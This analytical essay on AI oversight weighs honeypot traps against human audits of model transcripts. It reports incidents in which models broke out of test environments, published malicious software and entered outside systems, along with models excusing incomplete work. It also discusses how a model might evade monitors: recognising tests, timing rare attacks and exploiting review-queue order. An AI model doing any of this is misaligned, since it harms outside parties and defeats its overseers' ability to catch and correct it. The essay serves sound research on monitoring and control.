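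A second filter leaves few enough cases for people to review, but it also removes some of the real ones. thezvi calculates that Anthropic's second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's tests it also removed most of the true cases. In the invented example, such a filter might leave 54 false alarms and four real cases. People can read all 58 and should find those four, but they won't see the six real cases that the filter removed.

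Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The first filtering stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a reviewer. Anthropic thinks the second stage probably dropped them because it concentrates on the gravest threats. To test that stage, Anthropic hid five transcripts from a staged attack in a day of normal traffic, and four of them reached the end. With only five transcripts, the true share that would get through could plausibly be between about 28% and 99%. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring how many real cases the new version would drop.

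### Random and targeted samples

In targeted sampling, people read the exchanges that a monitor rates most suspicious. This finds the most misconduct per hour of reading, but it can't show how much the monitor misses, because nobody reads the other exchanges. To estimate that, people also have to read a random sample of those exchanges.

In the invented week, the monitor did not flag 990,000 exchanges. If reviewers read 3,000 of them at random and find no misconduct, the 95% upper bound on the rate of misconduct is 0.1%, or 990 missed cases, when the true number is one. To bring the bound below 100 cases, they would have to read about 30,000 exchanges and still find none. At ten minutes each, that would take roughly 5,000 hours.

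A random sample is much better at revealing a common failure than at ruling out a rare one. If the monitor missed every case of one kind of misconduct that occurs in 1% of exchanges, a random sample of 300 exchanges would have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

Reviewers can find more misconduct in the same hours by sampling some groups of exchanges more heavily. The second filter discarded about 9,940 flagged exchanges, five of which contained misconduct, so a randomly chosen discarded exchange is about 500 times as likely to contain misconduct as one the monitor never flagged. The developer could have people read every exchange that survives the filter, one in ten of those it discards, and one in 10,000 of those never flagged. The developer would then count each case found among the discarded exchanges as ten when estimating the total amount of misconduct.

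This works only if every exchange has some known chance of selection. Anthropic leaves some kinds of internal use out of its monitoring, and thezvi argues that every output should have at least a small random chance of review, however harmless it seems. Running an automated monitor on a random sample, such as Anthropic's 0.02% sample, covers more kinds of work, but the monitor will still miss any kind of sabotage it can't detect, so a person also has to read some of the exchanges it didn't flag.

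Anthropic did this for two automated systems, the monitor it uses during training and the grader for its automated behavioural tests. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, and they chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't depend on a model's score. They didn't find many important cases that the systems had missed, but Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts they read. If they spent ten of those hours on randomly sampled transcripts, at ten minutes each, they would have read only 60. Even if none of the 60 contained a missed case, the upper bound on the rate of missed cases would be 5%.

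### Rare and subtle misconduct

Even a perfect reviewer can't find misconduct in work that the audit doesn't cover. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably attack more than once, which would give the monitors several chances to catch it. Its calculation assumes that the model takes each good opportunity with the same probability, chosen to maximise the chance of exactly one attack. With many opportunities, the model would still attack exactly once only about 37% of the time, and the rest of the time it would attack either never or at least twice.

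However, in more than half of that 63%, the model never attacks. Among the cases where it does, about 58% involve a single attack. The argument is therefore weaker for a model that is both cautious and good at controlling its own rate of misconduct. Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview could choose its rate so precisely, but a more capable model might come closer.

People may also read the right transcript and fail to recognise sabotage. Anthropic believes its monitors catch most kinds of misconduct by coding agents when they read the relevant transcript, but it makes an exception for deliberate underperformance. METR noticed that Opus 4.6 often made excuses for incomplete work, such as calling a problem "directionally correct" or "unlikely to affect core functionality". A careless engineer might write the same thing, so to judge whether the excuse is honest, a reviewer has to know the project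 well enough to tell whether the problem matters, and few people may.

Reviewers have also rejected correct warnings. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, but people dismissed some flags as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use too long. Anthropic is now tightening its rules for dismissing a flag. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's on-call staff likewise let a test continue after a correct security alert. A developer can measure this error by slipping known cases of misconduct into the reviewers' queue, much as Anthropic did with its second filter.

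### Discovery after the harm

An audit usually begins after the model has acted. This may be soon enough if staff can restore a file or withdraw a faulty result, but not if the model has already attacked another company. Recent incidents show the delay can be much longer than the review itself.

The first of the three incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during hacking exercises happened in April 2026. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes in a letter to Anthropic that the review started two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

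Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. It says its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of those transcripts afterwards. The incidents could be found by searching the logs, but nobody had a reason to look for three months. Staff found out about the unmonitored sub-agent only because of the damage it did.

Faster monitoring can shorten the delay. Anthropic has since built a system for its internal hacking tests that blocks an attempt to break out before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But such a system has to judge each step before its consequences are visible, and every false alarm interrupts somebody's work. A slower audit can review the whole task after it finishes, so it is better suited to misconduct that only becomes clear from several steps.

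### The cost of reviewing

Reading the 50 trajectories each week may be a small part of the auditing work. If each took an hour to review, a hypothetical figure, the reading would fill a little more than one full-time job. But Anthropic's reviewers are researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems, and they could otherwise be building traps or safeguards. A confirmed case can also require a much larger investigation to search for similar actions and find the cause.

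The burden of human review grows quickly when flags arrive faster than people can judge them. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and a person had to rule on every one that its monitors flagged. It froze changes to those tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. The freeze affected training rather than audits of real work, but an audit team could fall behind in the same way as agents do more.

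Audits also require the developer to keep records that some people don't want kept. Customers who chose a service that stores none of their data may object to a 30-day retention rule. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blogger predicts that heavily regulated customers will start to leave, which is the blogger's view, not Anthropic's. Records of internal work raise fewer contractual problems, though they may contain private information about staff.

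Auditing has a less visible drawback if the developer uses the findings to train the model. thezvi warns that this could teach models to hide their reasoning, which would make later audits less useful. But developers naturally want to correct the misconduct they find, and Anthropic lists changes to training among its possible responses. Fixing the task that encouraged the behaviour is probably safer than penalising the reasoning that revealed it.

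## Dividing a fixed budget between traps and audits

Developers use traps to estimate whether a model would attempt misconduct, and audits to look for attempts it has already made. Both take up the same experts' limited time. When Anthropic resumed most of the training it had paused in 2026, it left some high-risk training environments off until people could review them. Control evaluations test whether safeguards would hold against a model trying to defeat them. Researchers who run these evaluations often fix the share of actions that people may review and measure safety at that share. A developer has to choose the share itself when dividing its experts' time.

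### Catches per hour

A simple way to compare traps and audits is to estimate how many times each would catch a misaligned model per hour of expert work. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose a trap takes 40 hours to build, the developer runs it 25 times, and an expert spends 24 minutes judging each run. Building and judging then take a combined two hours per run. If a misaligned model takes the fake opportunity in 2% of runs, traps produce 0.02 / 2 = 0.01 catches per hour.

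An audit of one real action takes 15 minutes, so a reviewer can check four an hour. If one action in 10,000 is bad and reviewers recognise half of the bad ones they read, audits produce 4 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.0002 catches per hour. Traps produce 50 times as many catches per hour.

Suppose an automated filter ranks the actions by how suspicious they look, and 80% of the bad ones are in the top 1%. Reviewers who read only that 1% come across bad actions 80 times as often, which raises the rate for audits to 0.016 per hour, above the rate for traps. If the top 1% contained only half of the bad actions, the two rates would be equal.

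| Use of expert time | Catches per hour | Hours per catch |
|---|---|---|
| Trap runs | 0.01 | 100 |
| Audits of random actions | 0.0002 | 5,000 |
| Audits of the most suspicious 1% | 0.016 | 63 |
| Audits of the other 99% | 0.00004 | 25,000 |

Audits keep their lead only until reviewers have read the whole suspicious pool. If the model takes 100,000 actions in a month, the most suspicious 1% contains 1,000 actions, which take 250 hours to read. Eight of these actions are bad, and reviewers recognise about four of them. The other 99,000 actions contain only two bad ones, so any further hour is much better spent on traps.

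Real misconduct can be even rarer than in the example. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. According to a passage from the announcement quoted by the software blogger Willison (2026), the incidents involved six runs, which is about one in 23,500. A person who read runs at random for 15 minutes each, and recognised every bad one, would need about 5,900 hours to find one. Fifteen minutes per run is optimistic, since each bad run contained at least ten hours of active work.

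Anthropic used AI to search transcripts for incidents. The search missed some transcripts, including the one with the fourth incident, so Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as severe. At 15 minutes each, people would have needed 2.3 million hours to read the flagged transcripts. The case for audits therefore depends mostly on how well the filter selects transcripts for review, and a developer with a poor filter may do better to spend some of its expert time improving it.

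### Irreversible harm and diffuse sabotage

Measuring catches per hour gives every catch equal weight, but an audit finds misconduct only after it has happened. If the developer can't undo the damage, the catch only helps to prevent the next attempt.

In the example, filtered audits produce 1.6 times as many catches as traps, so they are the better use of the budget only if a late catch from an audit is worth more than 62.5% as much as a catch from a trap. For a theft of weights, a late catch is probably worth much less than that, so the developer should favour traps and safeguards that block an action before it happens.

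One of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July shows how much can happen before a review. Mythos 5 published malicious software in the public library from which people install most Python programs, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. A later simulation of the incident harmed nobody, and in it Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

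Diffuse sabotage makes both traps and audits less effective. Suppose a model does slightly worse work in one action out of 100, and a reviewer recognises only one in 100 of those as deliberate. Audits of random actions would produce 0.0004 catches per hour, and most of the catches would still look like ordinary mistakes. A short trap would probably produce none. Anthropic warned in a filing for its planned share offering that its monitoring might miss subtle or diffuse misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. A developer worried about this threat should reserve some hours for comparing the model's performance across many tasks.

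### Traps that fail together

If the model recognises every trap, the traps catch nothing and any useful audit is better. The developer usually won't know whether this is the case, and comparing average catch rates can hide the risk. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 95% chance that its traps are useless against a misaligned model, and that otherwise they work as in the example. The traps would still average 0.0005 catches per hour, more than twice the rate for random audits. A developer that followed the average would spend its whole budget on traps and have a 95% chance of being unable to catch the model.

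The 2% in the example could therefore mean that each run has an independent 2% chance of catching any misaligned model, or that half of all misaligned models recognise every trap while the other half take the bait in 4% of runs. Similarly, audit reviewers who recognise half of all bad actions might have a 50% chance of recognising each one, or they might recognise every bad action by some models and none by others.

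The table shows the chance of catching a misaligned model at least once under each of these possibilities, given a budget of 200 hours. It assumes a weaker filter that puts only 25% of bad actions in the top 1%, so audits produce 0.005 catches per hour, half as many as traps.

| Use of 200 hours | Every trap run and audit succeeds or fails separately | Half of models evade all traps, and a separate half evade all audits | The same half of models evade both |
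|---|---|---|---|
| All traps | 87% | 49% | 49% |
| All audits | 63% | 43% | 43% |
| Half on each | 78% | 61% | 48% |

If each run succeeds or fails independently, the developer should spend the whole budget on traps. If some models always recognise traps, a mixed budget is clearly better, even though traps still produce twice as many catches per hour on average. After 50 trap runs, the developer already has an 87% chance of catching any model that takes bait at all. Another 50 runs would take 100 hours and raise that chance to 98%, but they would not catch the models that recognise traps. Auditing for the same 100 hours can catch some of those models.

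Traps can also all fail for the same reason, even if the model doesn't recognise a test. Anthropic trained a model to introduce bugs into code only after people had used it in several sessions that shared a memory file. The company's pre-release alignment tests missed this model, though they had caught the misaligned models in all earlier exercises of this kind. Anthropic's monitoring of ordinary use detected the bad behaviour. A hundred more single-session traps would also have missed it, because each would have ended before the behaviour began.

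Anthropic treats real use inside the company as its main protection against models that recognise tests, since real work contains no test to recognise. But it notes that this work may be less varied and less adversarial than its tests, and might not bring out behaviour that appears only in strange or extreme situations. Traps can cover those situations, so each method can catch some behaviour that the other misses.

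The last column shows that moving hours between traps and audits makes almost no difference if the models that recognise traps are also the ones that evade reviewers. There is some reason to worry about this, because Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests, and understand how it monitors them, better than its researchers believe. A single improvement in a model's understanding of its situation could weaken both methods.

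thezvi adds that a model's ability to recognise tests undermines them far more if the model is dangerously misaligned. The average result for all models may then be too optimistic about the ones that matter most. A developer can reduce the overlap by choosing audits that don't rely on the model's own account of its actions. For example, reviewers could check changed files and network records before they read its reasoning.

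### When the model expects audits

Researchers have studied audits as a game in which the person under review knows the policy. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, use the example of a hospital that checks whether its staff have looked at patients' records without permission. The hospital chooses how likely it is to audit each target and how harshly it will punish a violation. An employee who knows those choices then picks the most attractive target. If the hospital audits the target with probability p, the employee can expect

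p × (payoff if audited − penalty) + (1 − p) × payoff if not audited

Suppose, with invented values, that a violation is worth 1 if nobody audits it and 0 if somebody does. With a penalty of 1, the hospital has to audit half of the cases to make the violation not worth trying. With a penalty of 9, it has to audit only 10%. A harsher penalty can therefore replace some audits, but Blocki and colleagues include a cost that rises with the penalty even if the hospital never imposes it, because a fearful workplace is less productive.

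For a fixed penalty, standard methods can find the best audit policy. Choosing the penalty at the same time is much harder, but Blocki and colleagues provide an algorithm that gets as close to the best answer as the user wants. As in the two-site honeypot example, the auditor generally leaves some targets unaudited and audits the others just enough that the employee gains nothing by switching to them.

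For an AI developer, the equivalent penalty is a commitment to retrain or withdraw a model after confirmed misconduct. This deters a model only if it expects reviewers to recognise what it did. Blocki and colleagues also assume that someone outside the hospital, such as a journalist, eventually discovers the violations that audits miss, but a developer can't count on outsiders to discover subtle sabotage of its own research.

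Deterrence may also require a minimum amount of auditing. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models agents that can gain by overstating their type and an auditor with a fixed budget for checking their reports. If the budget per agent is below a certain level, every agent claims to be the highest type, and the auditor does best by spending the whole budget on those claims. The closest equivalent in AI work is probably agents that exaggerate how well they did a task. A small audit team shouldn't assume that its presence discourages misconduct, and should concentrate on the claims that would do the most damage if false.

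The order of review matters too. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) describes an organisation that receives several types of alert and can't inspect them all. The auditor chooses which types to inspect first and sets a threshold for each. The more harmless alerts there are among the earlier types, the less time remains for the later ones. If reviewers always emptied the first queue, a busy week could leave the others unread, and a model with this information could choose misconduct that raises only a low-priority alert. Limiting each queue and varying the order somewhat makes that harder.

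Experts also differ in what they can check. In *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), each auditor can check only certain targets, because they may lack the expertise or authority for the rest. A security engineer may be able to judge a suspicious login but not a doubtful statistical analysis. A developer with 100 hours from security engineers and 100 hours from researchers therefore has two separate budgets to divide between traps and audits. It may make sense to put most of the engineers' time into traps for privilege escalation and most of the researchers' time into audits of research, or to put the engineers mostly on audits and the researchers mostly on traps.

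### Fake cases in the review queue

A developer can estimate how many bad actions its reviewers miss by hiding known cases of misconduct in the review queue. Airports do something similar, called threat image projection, using software that adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the fake threats give screeners regular feedback and measure their performance. At many airports in Europe, screeners who find too few fake threats have to take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

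Fake cases are especially useful because people get worse at finding things that rarely appear. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. At 2%, they are less willing to report a target, decide sooner that an image is clear, and look at fewer objects in it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes the same difficulty in breast screening, where about three or four women in 1,000 have cancer. In the budget example, bad actions are 30 to 40 times rarer than these cancers among all actions, but about twice as common as the cancers in the filtered pool.

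Adding 12 fake cases to the pool of 1,000 actions would take three more hours to review and raise the share of bad items from 0.8% to about 2%. At that rate, reviewers would still miss a larger share of the bad items than they would if half of all items were bad. To reach 50%, the developer would have to add almost 1,000 fake cases, which would nearly double the work. A few fake cases are therefore much better for measuring how well reviewers catch bad items than for improving their attention.

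Estimating how often reviewers recognise misconduct also takes more than a few fake cases. If they recognise six out of 12, the true rate could plausibly be from about 21% to 79%. If they recognise 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40–60%. At 12 fake cases a month, collecting 100 results would take more than eight months. Once the developer has a good estimate, it can correct its totals for the real cases reviewers missed. If reviewers recognise half of the fake cases and find four real ones, the pool probably contained about eight real cases.

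This correction depends on how realistic the fake cases are. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to judge the realism of 600 images from an airport where screeners had found 88% of the fake threats. After adjusting for the extra missed threats in the sample, they found that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. In earlier interviews, screeners described a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. A score based on such images may overstate how well screeners find real threats, and screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead.

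Suppose there are eight real cases, and reviewers of AI work recognise 88% of the fake cases but only half of the real ones. They would find four real cases, and the developer would divide four by 0.88 and estimate a total of about 4.5 instead of eight.

Most of the unrealistic images were ones where the software had placed a threat among loose items in a tray. Of these, 65% had a flaw or an unrealistic scenario, compared with 8% of the images where it placed the threat in a bag. Among the bag images, the cluttered ones looked more realistic. A fake case of AI misconduct may likewise be more convincing inside a long record of ordinary work than in a short transcript where little else happens.

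Misconduct will also be harder to find in long records. In one of Anthropic's monitor tests, adding about 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless text before and after the misconduct cut the detection rate from 87% to 32%. Anthropic says this test is less like its real system, which runs the monitor many times during a long transcript. Human reviewers may also miss more in long records, so a developer that tested them only on short fake cases could overestimate how much misconduct they would find.

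Traps are a good source of fake cases. When a prompted model organism takes a trap in a copy of the company's code, the transcript shows misconduct in a realistic setting. The developer can remove the instruction that gave the model its bad goal and put the rest of the transcript in the reviewers' queue. It should keep a private list of these cases so that it can tell reviewers the correct answer after they decide, and so that nobody investigates an event that never happened.

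Where the developer inserts the cases determines what the test measures. If the cases go in before the automated filter, either the filter or the reviewer may miss them. Inserting them after the filter tests only the reviewer. Anthropic's test with five hidden transcripts measured its filter, not the people who read what the filter lets through.

### From audit findings to new traps

Audits can also show trap designers situations they failed to imagine. When Anthropic reviewed its logs in 2026, it found that its models had accidentally encountered a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted limits. Anthropic had never tested its models on this kind of exercise before the review.

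Anthropic then built tests based on its own incidents and some from other companies. One is a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted systems. Another copies part of the attack on Hugging Face, and others can't be completed without probing or breaking the barrier around the test environment. Mythos 5 was the most prone of the models to act against outsiders or leave its test environment. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved this way about 30% of the time, but only after stating that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what these results mean for real work.

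At a hit rate of 80% and two hours per run, traps like these would produce 0.4 catches per hour, 25 times the rate of the filtered audits in the example. But the developer already knows about the behaviour they test for, so they are mainly useful for checking whether a new model has the same problem. They are a poor substitute for further audits, because they cover only the kinds of misconduct that somebody has already found. Anthropic thinks its tests probably still have other gaps.

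The known incidents also gave Anthropic a way to test its monitors. New monitors that scan the model's reasoning after the event would have caught every incident except the Mythos 5 one, where the reasoning would have led them to classify the environment as simulated and nobody as at risk. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Without the confirmed cases, Anthropic might have assumed that the new monitors placed this sort of misconduct near the top of the queue. In the budget example, the same mistake would mean that the 80% figure for the filter was too high and the developer was spending too much on reading its output.

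### Setting the split

The best split changes over a model's life. Before release, the developer has little real work to audit and can still withhold the model, so most of the hours should go to traps. Trial use inside the company then provides the first real actions to audit, and the share spent on audits should grow as the model takes on more work. Anthropic also varies its reliance on each method with the kind of misalignment. It considers its pre-release tests better evidence about bad goals that affect a model's behaviour widely, and it relies more on monitored use for misconduct that appears only in narrow circumstances.

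Suppose a developer has 400 expert hours a month to test a model already in use, and the first example's figures apply, with 80% of bad actions in the top 1%. It could spend 250 hours on the suspicious pool, three on fake cases, and 25 on 100 randomly chosen actions from outside the pool, in case the filter misses a common failure. The remaining 122 hours would be enough for 61 trap runs. If the runs are independent, they have about a 71% chance of catching a misaligned model. If half of such models recognise every trap, the chance falls to about 46%, though the audits might also catch the model.

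No developer appears to have published how it splits its budget between traps and audits. Anthropic's monitoring figures don't include the hours its experts spend on reviews or on building and judging honeypots. A developer therefore has to start with a guess and record the hours and confirmed cases for each method. After a few months it can move some hours to the method with better results, but it shouldn't drop either one just because of a run of clean results.
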